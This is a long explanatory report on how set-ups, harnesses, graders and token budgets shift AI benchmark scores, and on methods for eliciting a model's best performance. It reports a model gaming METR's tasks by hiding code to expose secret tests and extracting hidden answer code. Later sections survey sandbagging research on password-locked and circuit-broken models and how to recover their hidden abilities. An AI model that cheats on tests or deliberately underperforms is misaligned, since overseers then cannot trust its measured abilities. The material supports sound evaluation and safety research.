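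Almost no one expects that level of reliability from a coding agent that finishes 72 out of 100 tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to its rare, serious mistakes. To know that an agent deletes a production database in fewer than one run in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 runs without a deletion, all on the company's own mix of work and with the same model and harness.

Tests for dangerous abilities reverse the usual goal, because testers hope to see no successes. If a model fails in all of 100 independent attempts to break into a computer system, its success rate could still be as high as 3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who can try 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once. The 3% bound also applies only to the prompt, tools and time limit that the testers used, which an attacker could change.

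## How the set-up and the scoring rule change the score

A coding agent works in a loop. The harness builds a prompt from the task, some standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of the run so far, and sends it to the model. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command to run the tests. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the record, shortens the record if it is too long and calls the model again. This continues until the model finishes or hits a limit, and a grader then scores the result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that every step involves a design choice, yet scores are usually published with only the model's name.

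Recent measurements show that the set-up and the scoring rule have large effects on scores. These effects differ too much between systems and tasks for testers to correct every score by the same amount.

### Prompt wording

Rewording a prompt hardly changes strong models' scores on questions that have one right answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models got 97–99% on questions from the American law-school admission test, whether they received no special instructions, an instruction to act as an expert, or a fixed answer format. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tried four wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%.

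Small models that use tools are more sensitive to wording. *MemToC* (2026) tested what they do when a tool's output conflicts with their own answer. Across three wordings of the questions, the rate at which a model kept its own answer varied by 7 to 15 points, as much as most differences between models. One model ranked highest under one wording and lowest under another. Deleting a sentence that only told the model it could not call the tool again made the model 9.3 points less likely to follow the tool when it was right.

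The largest effects appear when the prompt leaves the model to decide what to do. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents open-ended instructions, and a Llama model produced some work in 53% of runs. When the instructions were reworded in two ways that kept the same meaning, it produced some work in 80% to 100% of runs. These rates are rough because each condition had only ten runs. *AlienBench* (2026) rates the novelty of model outputs on a 10-point scale. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings.

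A likely explanation is that rewording a vague request can suggest a different task, while rewording an exam question leaves the task the same. If so, wording changes propensity more than skill, which fits Johnson's survey questions about religion. *The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes running each problem in many equivalent wordings and reporting the worst, original and best accuracy. These figures show how much wording matters for one system on one test, but they don't provide a correction factor for other systems or tests.

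### Harnesses and tools

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of long programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness. Six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart, so changing the harness moved one model's score by 9.5 points, about twice the spread between models. Giving an agent more tools doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

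Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to support their thesis that harnesses often matter more than models when the models are close. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) covers the original SWE-bench leaderboard more broadly. Among models listed there with at least two harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst score is 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same model and harness differ by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and small updates account for part of the gap. The paper also fits one number for each harness and one for each model. The harness numbers span 37.6 points, and the model numbers span 47.9. The fit is very close, but this proves little because it uses 16 adjustable numbers to match 20 scores.

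Rankings change less than scores do when the harness changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that the order of models stays roughly the same in a new harness, and suggests this is partly because it is hard to build a harness that lifts a weak model past a much stronger one. The reversals that Zhang and colleagues report are compatible with this finding because they involve models with similar scores. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, adding one search tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of harness therefore matters most to a buyer comparing the top few models on a leaderboard.

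### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to drop or condense some of it. The clearest measurements of how this affects scores come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with how many people needed, not just on the share of games won.

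GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to two features of the official harness. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh every time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the earliest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long, instead of dropping old messages. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

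In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. These scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, but the gap is large at every setting.

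| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The run at maximum effort also cost less with the Provider Adapter, at $17,332 against $26,098 with the other harness. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter on the combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses.

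No fixed correction turns one column into the other, since the gap varies from 36 to 80 points for a single model. A correction taken from another model also fails. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the record multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.9, but multiplying Astra's 62.7% by 2.9 gives an impossible 182%. Multiplying the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) keeps the result below 100%. Sol's odds rose by a factor of about four, which would raise Astra's score from 62.7% to 87% at maximum effort and from 17.5% to 46% at low effort. Astra's scores rose to 98.6% and 98.0%. Part of the mismatch may come from the different games, since Sol's figures are for the public set and Astra's are for a partly private one.

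Comparisons that ignore the harness can mislead badly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Machine resources and repeated runs

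Coding agents run programs, and a limit on the machine's memory or processor can end a run early. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six resource levels. At the strictest level, the machine stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no cap, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than at the strictest level.

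Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes from brief spikes in memory use. The score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for instance, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the installation crashes, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

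Raising the memory limit prevents crashes, which removes a fault in the test, but it also allows heavier methods, which changes what the agent can do. The level at which the second effect takes over from the first depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points until they know that the resources matched. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They run each task with ample resources and then choose a limit that doesn't affect the results.

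Network access can affect scores more than memory does, and it affects some models more than others. The coding-tool company Cursor restricted network access and hid each repository's history to stop agents from looking up published solutions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point, while Opus 4.8's fell by 9.1 points.

Even an identical set-up gives different scores on different runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. With one run per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove random choice from the model's output.

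Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation, but many harness comparisons are too small to distinguish an effect from it. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the harness on 15 customer-service tasks, and GPT-4o's success rate moved by up to 27 percentage points, or four tasks. Run-to-run noise alone moved the result by about two tasks.

### Graders

A grader may be a set of software tests, an answer key, a person or another language model. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score on a test of office tasks rose from 49% to 57% after corrections to some answers, task wordings and grading rules. The corrections affected at most about 14% of the tasks.

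Language models serve as judges where no answer key exists, and different judges apply different standards. Messing had three models judge 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the average score, while the wording of the judges' prompt on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. A tester who reworded the prompt many times but used only one judge would have missed most of the uncertainty.

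The form of the judge's question also affects the score. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked judges which of two answers was better, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. Testers can correct this bias simply by showing every pair in both orders. It is one of the few effects here that they can remove completely, because they know its direction and can create an equal bias in the opposite direction.

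### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A scoring rule also has to cover right results that a system reaches in a forbidden way. METR (2026), an independent research organisation, faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR infers it from successes and failures on software tasks of many lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task ruled out. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

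METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same data.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each rule is a flawed measure of what the model can do. Counting cheating as failure may understate its skill, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with tasks it never solved in the intended sense. Discarding the runs with cheating is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, since a model that steals the answer isn't attempting the task. But the remaining runs aren't a random sample, and METR had no data left for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length.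 The interval for this rule therefore runs from less than two days' work to several years'.

The right way to score a run in which the model cheats depends on what the score is for. A company that asks for working software gains nothing from code that only fools the tests, so it makes sense to score that code as a failure. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model could do the work if it tried needs new runs in an environment without the loopholes. Closing the loopholes changes the set-up, so the new score would not simply be a corrected version of the old one. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of cheating's effect on the score may not carry over to another harness.

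METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best competing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### When the set-up is part of the system

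Whether the effect of a harness counts as an error depends on what the score is for. A company that plans to buy Claude Code wants to know how Claude Code performs, so the harness is part of what it is measuring. A company choosing a model for its own harness wants to know how the models compare in that harness, and scores from the providers' harnesses may mislead it.

Regulators may need to evaluate either a finished product or a model. If a law covers a finished product, such as a hiring tool, they need to test the product as people use it. In *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore AISI gives similar advice for systems in general, telling evaluators to access the system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, memory and content filters. But the European Union's rules on systemic risk classify models, and customers can put one model into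 many harnesses, so a score from any one harness is only a sample of the model's performance.

ARC Prize argues for a common harness. When all models use the same minimal interface, a difference in scores comes from the models or from how well each model suits that interface. If the harness is public, outsiders can inspect it and repeat the runs, and a provider can't gain points by rewriting it for one benchmark. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down.

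The objection to a common harness is that it suits some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept in the conversation, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions unlike their training. A model trained to rely on written notes might lose much less performance. Zhang and colleagues accept a common harness as one valid method, but concede that any standard harness contains design choices with this effect.

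OpenAI argues that testers should use the provider's recommended settings because these match what people use in its products. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, which it reported alongside a tripled score for its own model, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra showed the same kind of effect. However, a score obtained with a provider's harness doesn't show whether the result is due to the model or the harness. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between requests, so they can't check everything that passes from one move to the next.

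A tester can run both harnesses, so there is less conflict here than the debate suggests. ARC Prize now publishes results from both under separate labels. It also ran Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and search programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the people who set the human baseline had no such tools. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing every model in every harness, which also shows where the ranking reverses. The drawback is the number of runs, since testing five models in four harnesses takes twenty full runs of the benchmark.

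### Why more tasks don't average out the set-up

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, shows testers how to divide their effort between tasks and set-ups. A pupil's essay mark depends partly on the pupil, partly on the question and partly on the examiner. Testers estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, then calculate how precise the average would be with more questions or more examiners. In an AI test, the system corresponds to the pupil, the benchmark items to the questions, and the set-up to the examiner.

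A set-up that lowers every system's score equally does not affect comparisons between them. Zhang and colleagues report that switching harnesses on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points. A set-up distorts comparisons only when it changes some systems' scores more than others', and the spread of these differences is called the system-by-set-up variance.

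Take the coding agent that passes 72% of its tasks. If a pass scores 100 and a failure 0, the variance between items is 100² × 0.72 × 0.28, or about 2,000 squared points. Suppose the system-by-set-up variance is 16 squared points, so that a set-up typically favours or hampers the agent by about 4 points compared with other systems. With s set-ups and n items, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average, is

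√(16/s + 2,000/n).

| Set-ups | Items | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | √(16 + 4) | about 4.5 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | √(16 + 0.4) | about 4.0 points |
| 4 | 500 | √(4 + 4) | about 2.8 points |

With one set-up, using ten times as many items reduces the standard error by only half a point, and no number of items could bring it below 4 points. Using four set-ups reduces it much more and requires no extra runs if the tester gives each set-up a different 125 of the 500 items. When two systems have independent errors of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large. At 95% confidence, that difference must exceed about 12 points with one set-up and 500 items, or about 8 with four set-ups.

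The 16 disappears if the agent will only run in the tester's set-up. The standard error is then √(2,000/n), which is 2 points for 500 items and 0.6 for 5,000. Most published margins of error are calculated this way. They suit a buyer of that exact system but are far too narrow for a claim about the model in general. Messing included the variation from prompts and judges in two applications and found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

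Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. They express precision as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models alone. The same runs can therefore rank the pairs well even when they rank the models poorly.

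Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10. Adding items also has a limited effect in the invented example. If the models' true averages have a variance of 36 squared points, reliability is 36/(36 + 20) = 0.64 with one set-up and 500 items. It rises to 0.69 with one set-up and 5,000 items, and to 0.82 with four set-ups and 500 items.

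Nine of the 22 benchmarks behind these estimates come from a leaderboard that used only two or three harnesses for each, which is very little data for estimating how much harnesses vary. The method also treats the harnesses as a sample from a wider population, and nobody has a list of that population or knows how often people use each harness. Testing four versions of the same harness would make the standard error look small, but the tester would learn little about other harnesses.

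On MT-Bench, a test of conversation in which a judge marks each answer, Anand found that two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. A single judge could not reach a reliability of 0.8, a common threshold, however many questions were used. Asking the judge to choose between two answers instead raised one judge's maximum reliability to 0.99, so changing the scoring method improved reliability more than adding judges did.

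### What a report has to state

National AI institutes have begun to agree on what evaluators should record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft guide to automated benchmarks and asked for comments until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network brings together nine countries and the European Union.

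Its guidance starts with the purpose of the test. To compare outputs, evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, as Harding and Sharadin also hold. Readers therefore need to know whether the evaluators used common conditions, searched for the best performance or imitated real use.

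The network's members want evaluators to identify what they tested by recording the model version, the provider that served it, the reasoning effort, the sampling settings such as temperature, and whether safeguards were on. The provider matters because two companies can run the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. The guidance also covers the prompts, the version of the evaluation code, the number of items and trials, and how the evaluator combined several trials into one score. Evaluators who use a language model as a judge should check a sample of its decisions against human ones. All evaluators should report a measure of uncertainty and keep full logs of the runs and the grading.

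The network wrote this guidance for simpler tests than the ones in which harnesses matter most, and it refers readers elsewhere for the details of testing agents. The measurements above suggest what to add for an agent:

- the harness and its version, the tools, and what the harness keeps or drops when the record grows long
- network access, time limits, and both the guaranteed and the maximum machine resources, as Anthropic recommends
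- how the score treats crashes, refusals and cheating, with the result under other reasonable rules if the choice changes it much.

Testers may be unable to get some of this information. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, lists Terminal-Bench scores by combination of model and agent tool. It warns that some tools adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways testers cannot see or correct.

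Evaluators should also state what a margin of error covers. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent, and the second has a larger margin. Neither margin includes the effect of changing the harness unless the evaluator has tested several harnesses.

For the coding agent, an adequate statement might read: "Version 3 of the model, served by its developer at high reasoning effort, passed 72% of 500 tasks in version 2.1 of the developer's harness. We ran each task once, with a one-hour limit, up to 16 GB of memory and no internet access. We graded the results with software tests and counted crashes and cheating as failures. The margin of ±4 points covers the choice of tasks and chance in the runs, but not other harnesses." A company with a different harness could then see that the margin doesn't apply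 to its own setup.

Anand examined 628 research papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

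## Finding the best performance a system can give

Anyone asking whether a model could help an attacker needs to know its best achievable performance, but a test measures V(S, c) only for the set-ups the tester tried. A genuine success shows the system can do the task under those conditions. A failure may mean the system can't do it, or only that the tester chose a poor prompt, withheld a useful tool or stopped the run too early.

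Write V*(S) for the highest V(S, c) that any permitted set-up can reach. If a tester tries set-ups c₁ to cₘ, then

max[V(S, c₁), …, V(S, cₘ)] ≤ V*(S).

Trying another set-up can raise the left-hand side but never lower it, so testing gives a lower bound on the best performance.

This inequality holds for true success rates, but measured rates are also affected by chance. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester runs each on 100 tasks. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the highest of the 20 will be near 59% if the errors are independent. Reporting that figure would overstate the lower bound. The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

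Testers usually begin the search with prompts and tools, because these are easy to change. They often put a few worked examples in the prompt, but this doesn't always help. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, told models to answer MMLU questions wrongly and then tried to get correct answers anyway. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 73% and lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. A tester who had tried the method only on Mistral might have given up on it.

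### Repeated attempts

If a model finds a working answer in 5% of its attempts, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Someone breaking into a computer can reach that 64%, because a working attack is easy to recognise. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has to pick one at random, and stays at 5%. With an imperfect checker, the result lies in between. If the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, taking the first accepted answer gives a right one about 45% of the time.

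The calculation also assumes that every task has the same 5% chance. If the model instead has a 10% chance on half the tasks and none on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 20 attempts solve only about 44% of the tasks. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, 20 attempts solve 5%, the same as one attempt. Attempts are not independent when the model can see its earlier answers, or when it makes the same mistake every time. A tester therefore can't work out the gain from the average alone and needs to run several attempts at each task.

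In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit answers repeatedly within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with that feedback and 12.7 without it. The feedback probably mattered less there because an agent can learn a lot about its code by running it.

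A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, which suits a question about best performance. This scoring would overstate the performance of a system whose user needs one answer and can't check it. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

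When attempts can be repeated, the success rate also determines the average cost of a success. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $200 on average, which may be trivial for a criminal group but too much for a company with thousands of routine tickets.

### Token budgets

Evaluators can also let a single attempt run for longer. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which AISI and the security firm Irregular gave agents far larger token budgets than usual. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50 million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

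To illustrate the effect, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. An evaluator with a fixed budget soon has to stop while the score is still rising. AISI's tests covered only cyber tasks, and the samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

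McFadyen and colleagues, who include several AISI researchers, extended the budgets on five other benchmarks. Their agents could summarise a long record and resubmit answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
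| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Gains on the two coding benchmarks were small because evaluators already give coding agents generous budgets, so most of the benefit comes before the usual limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The gain on HealthBench was small because every model stopped improving within its low usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, as it can by running code, and help little where feedback is weak.

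In AISI's data on cyber and software tasks, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A tight token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks without affecting the short ones, which shortens the measured time horizon. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the length of task they complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

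Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. AISI's estimated trend in cyber horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. However, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's cyber suite even at 2.5 million tokens, so the difficulty of the tasks, rather than the token budget, limited the measurement for those two models.

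A score that has stopped rising is better evidence of a ceiling than one that is still rising, but the ceiling may apply only to the method that produced the score. People might have mistaken GPT-6 Astra's best score of 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness for its limit if nobody had tried the other harness.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers usually can't check how well an elicitation method works, because they don't know the model's best performance, which is what the method is supposed to find. To test these methods, they build models whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. A second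 team then tries to reach that score without using the password. The method is measured by how much of the gap between the scores with and without the password the team closes.

This design also represents sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A locked model is a crude stand-in because its designers wrote the rule for when it performs badly, but researchers can use it to test whether a method can recover an ability that a model has but does not show.

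Greenblatt and colleagues mostly tested fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single-letter answer carries so little information. Good demonstrations in one subject often also unlocked other subjects that had been locked by the same earlier training, even when each subject had its own password.

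Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked models did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below their own level with the password, however many examples the team used. This matters for testing the most advanced systems, because demonstrations as good as a system's best work may not be available. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had elicited Claude 3's dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

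Without good demonstrations, testers can use reinforcement learning, which lets the model try many answers and rewards the right ones. This works only if the model already gets some answers right. One procedure in the paper drew 640 answers per round and trained the model on the best 64. If 5% of the answers are right, each round has about 32 good examples. If one in 10,000 is right, a round has only a 6% chance of containing any. When a round has none, all 64 training examples are wrong, and the model may never improve. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's visible performance was very poor.

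In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues made the test harder by adding a second kind of model, which they called circuit-broken. They trained it further so that its internal processing is disrupted whenever the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but on code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. They recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have the access to do it.

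Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, reached a similar conclusion in a contest between a team that built models and a team that examined them. Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task restored full performance in every model with a hidden ability, while prompting was unreliable. Training on demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models were not underperforming, did not help. The examining team still misclassified three of the five models in the final round, partly because models without a hidden ability sometimes improved after training too.

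### Editing the model's internal state

A language model computes each word through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded a locked model's activations when it answered well and when it answered badly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, which they scale to length one. They then replaced the activations h with

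h − (h·v)v + t*v,

where h·v is the model's current position along that direction and t* is its average position when it answers well. The edit changes one coordinate at each of five chosen layers and leaves the rest of the activations alone.

On eleven password-locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice science questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Adding random noise to the model's parameters, a method from earlier work that takes less compute, recovered at most 3%.

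Hofstätter and colleagues had tried a related method, adding a push along a chosen direction, and it failed. Le and colleagues can explain why. In the model they studied most closely, accuracy stayed low until the coordinate had moved about 60% of the way to its value in good answers, then jumped. A push short of that point has almost no effect, so a tester who tried only small pushes would conclude that the ability was absent.

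Le and colleagues built a circuit-broken model, and all of their methods did badly on it. The activation edit made it slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, though the model scored almost as well as the original when it received the password.

Niyigaba and colleagues tested several methods on the models that Hofstätter's team had released and got a quite different ranking. Their results are accuracies on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of a Mistral model before and after training to follow instructions.

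| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Learned edit to selected components | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Fine-tuning, the most reliable method in the other experiments, did far worse on the password-locked models than five examples in a prompt. The choice of demonstrations may be the reason. Niyigaba and colleagues took the demonstrations from MMLU, but the knowledge hidden in the released models is about weapons and hacking. Taylor's team had found that demonstrations of other tasks don't unlock a model. A tester who used only fine-tuning would have set the lower bound for the locked base model at 28%, when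 a simple prompt reaches 58%. It is safer to try several kinds of method than to rely only on the one with the best record.

Real hidden abilities may also be harder to find than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues studied. They had trained their models to do the hidden task well, which probably made the ability easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had learned the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data.

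### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning might also teach the model the skill rather than bring out a hidden ability. With a password-locked model, researchers can tell which happened by supplying the password, but Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be clear with an ordinary model.

The amount of training helps show whether a model learned a new skill or already had it. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so a large jump after one example suggests that the skill was already there, whereas a hundred thousand examples could teach a great deal. A comparison model helps with the cases in between. Suppose a model rises from 30% to 70% after training on 50 demonstrations. If a model of similar size that is known to lack the skill rises only to 34% on the same demonstrations, most of the first model's improvement probably came from ability it already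 had. If the second model reaches 65%, most of the improvement was new learning. It is hard to find a comparison model that matches the first in everything but the skill.

Evidence from inside the model could help. Harding and Sharadin allow the success condition for an ability to cover a model's internal states as well as its outputs, so a test could require the model to represent certain properties of the question. Le and colleagues' activation edit gives a more direct argument, because it is the same for every question and so can't contain the answers. If the model answers correctly after the edit, the knowledge must have come from its own parameters.

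Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a similar edit to improve an ordinary, unlocked model. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after its final stage of training, took the difference in activations, and added a converted version of it to a 14-billion-parameter model that hadn't had that training. The larger model's score on a mathematics test rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored by its fully trained version. They conclude that such edits bring out abilities a model acquired in its early training, and they distinguish these latent abilities from absent ones, which only more training can supply. The inference is plausible, since one direction per layer can hold little mathematical knowledge. But the edit may mostly lead the model to write out its reasoning before answering, a habit that helps with mathematics and that a better prompt could also bring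 out.

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for a sign of suppressed ability that doesn't depend on a model's answers. They measured how closely the activity of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, rises and falls together. Connections within groups of heads weakened when the model was told to underperform, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. But the smallest drop, 0.31 percentage points, was only slightly larger than the largest change from rewording the honest instructions, 0.24 points.

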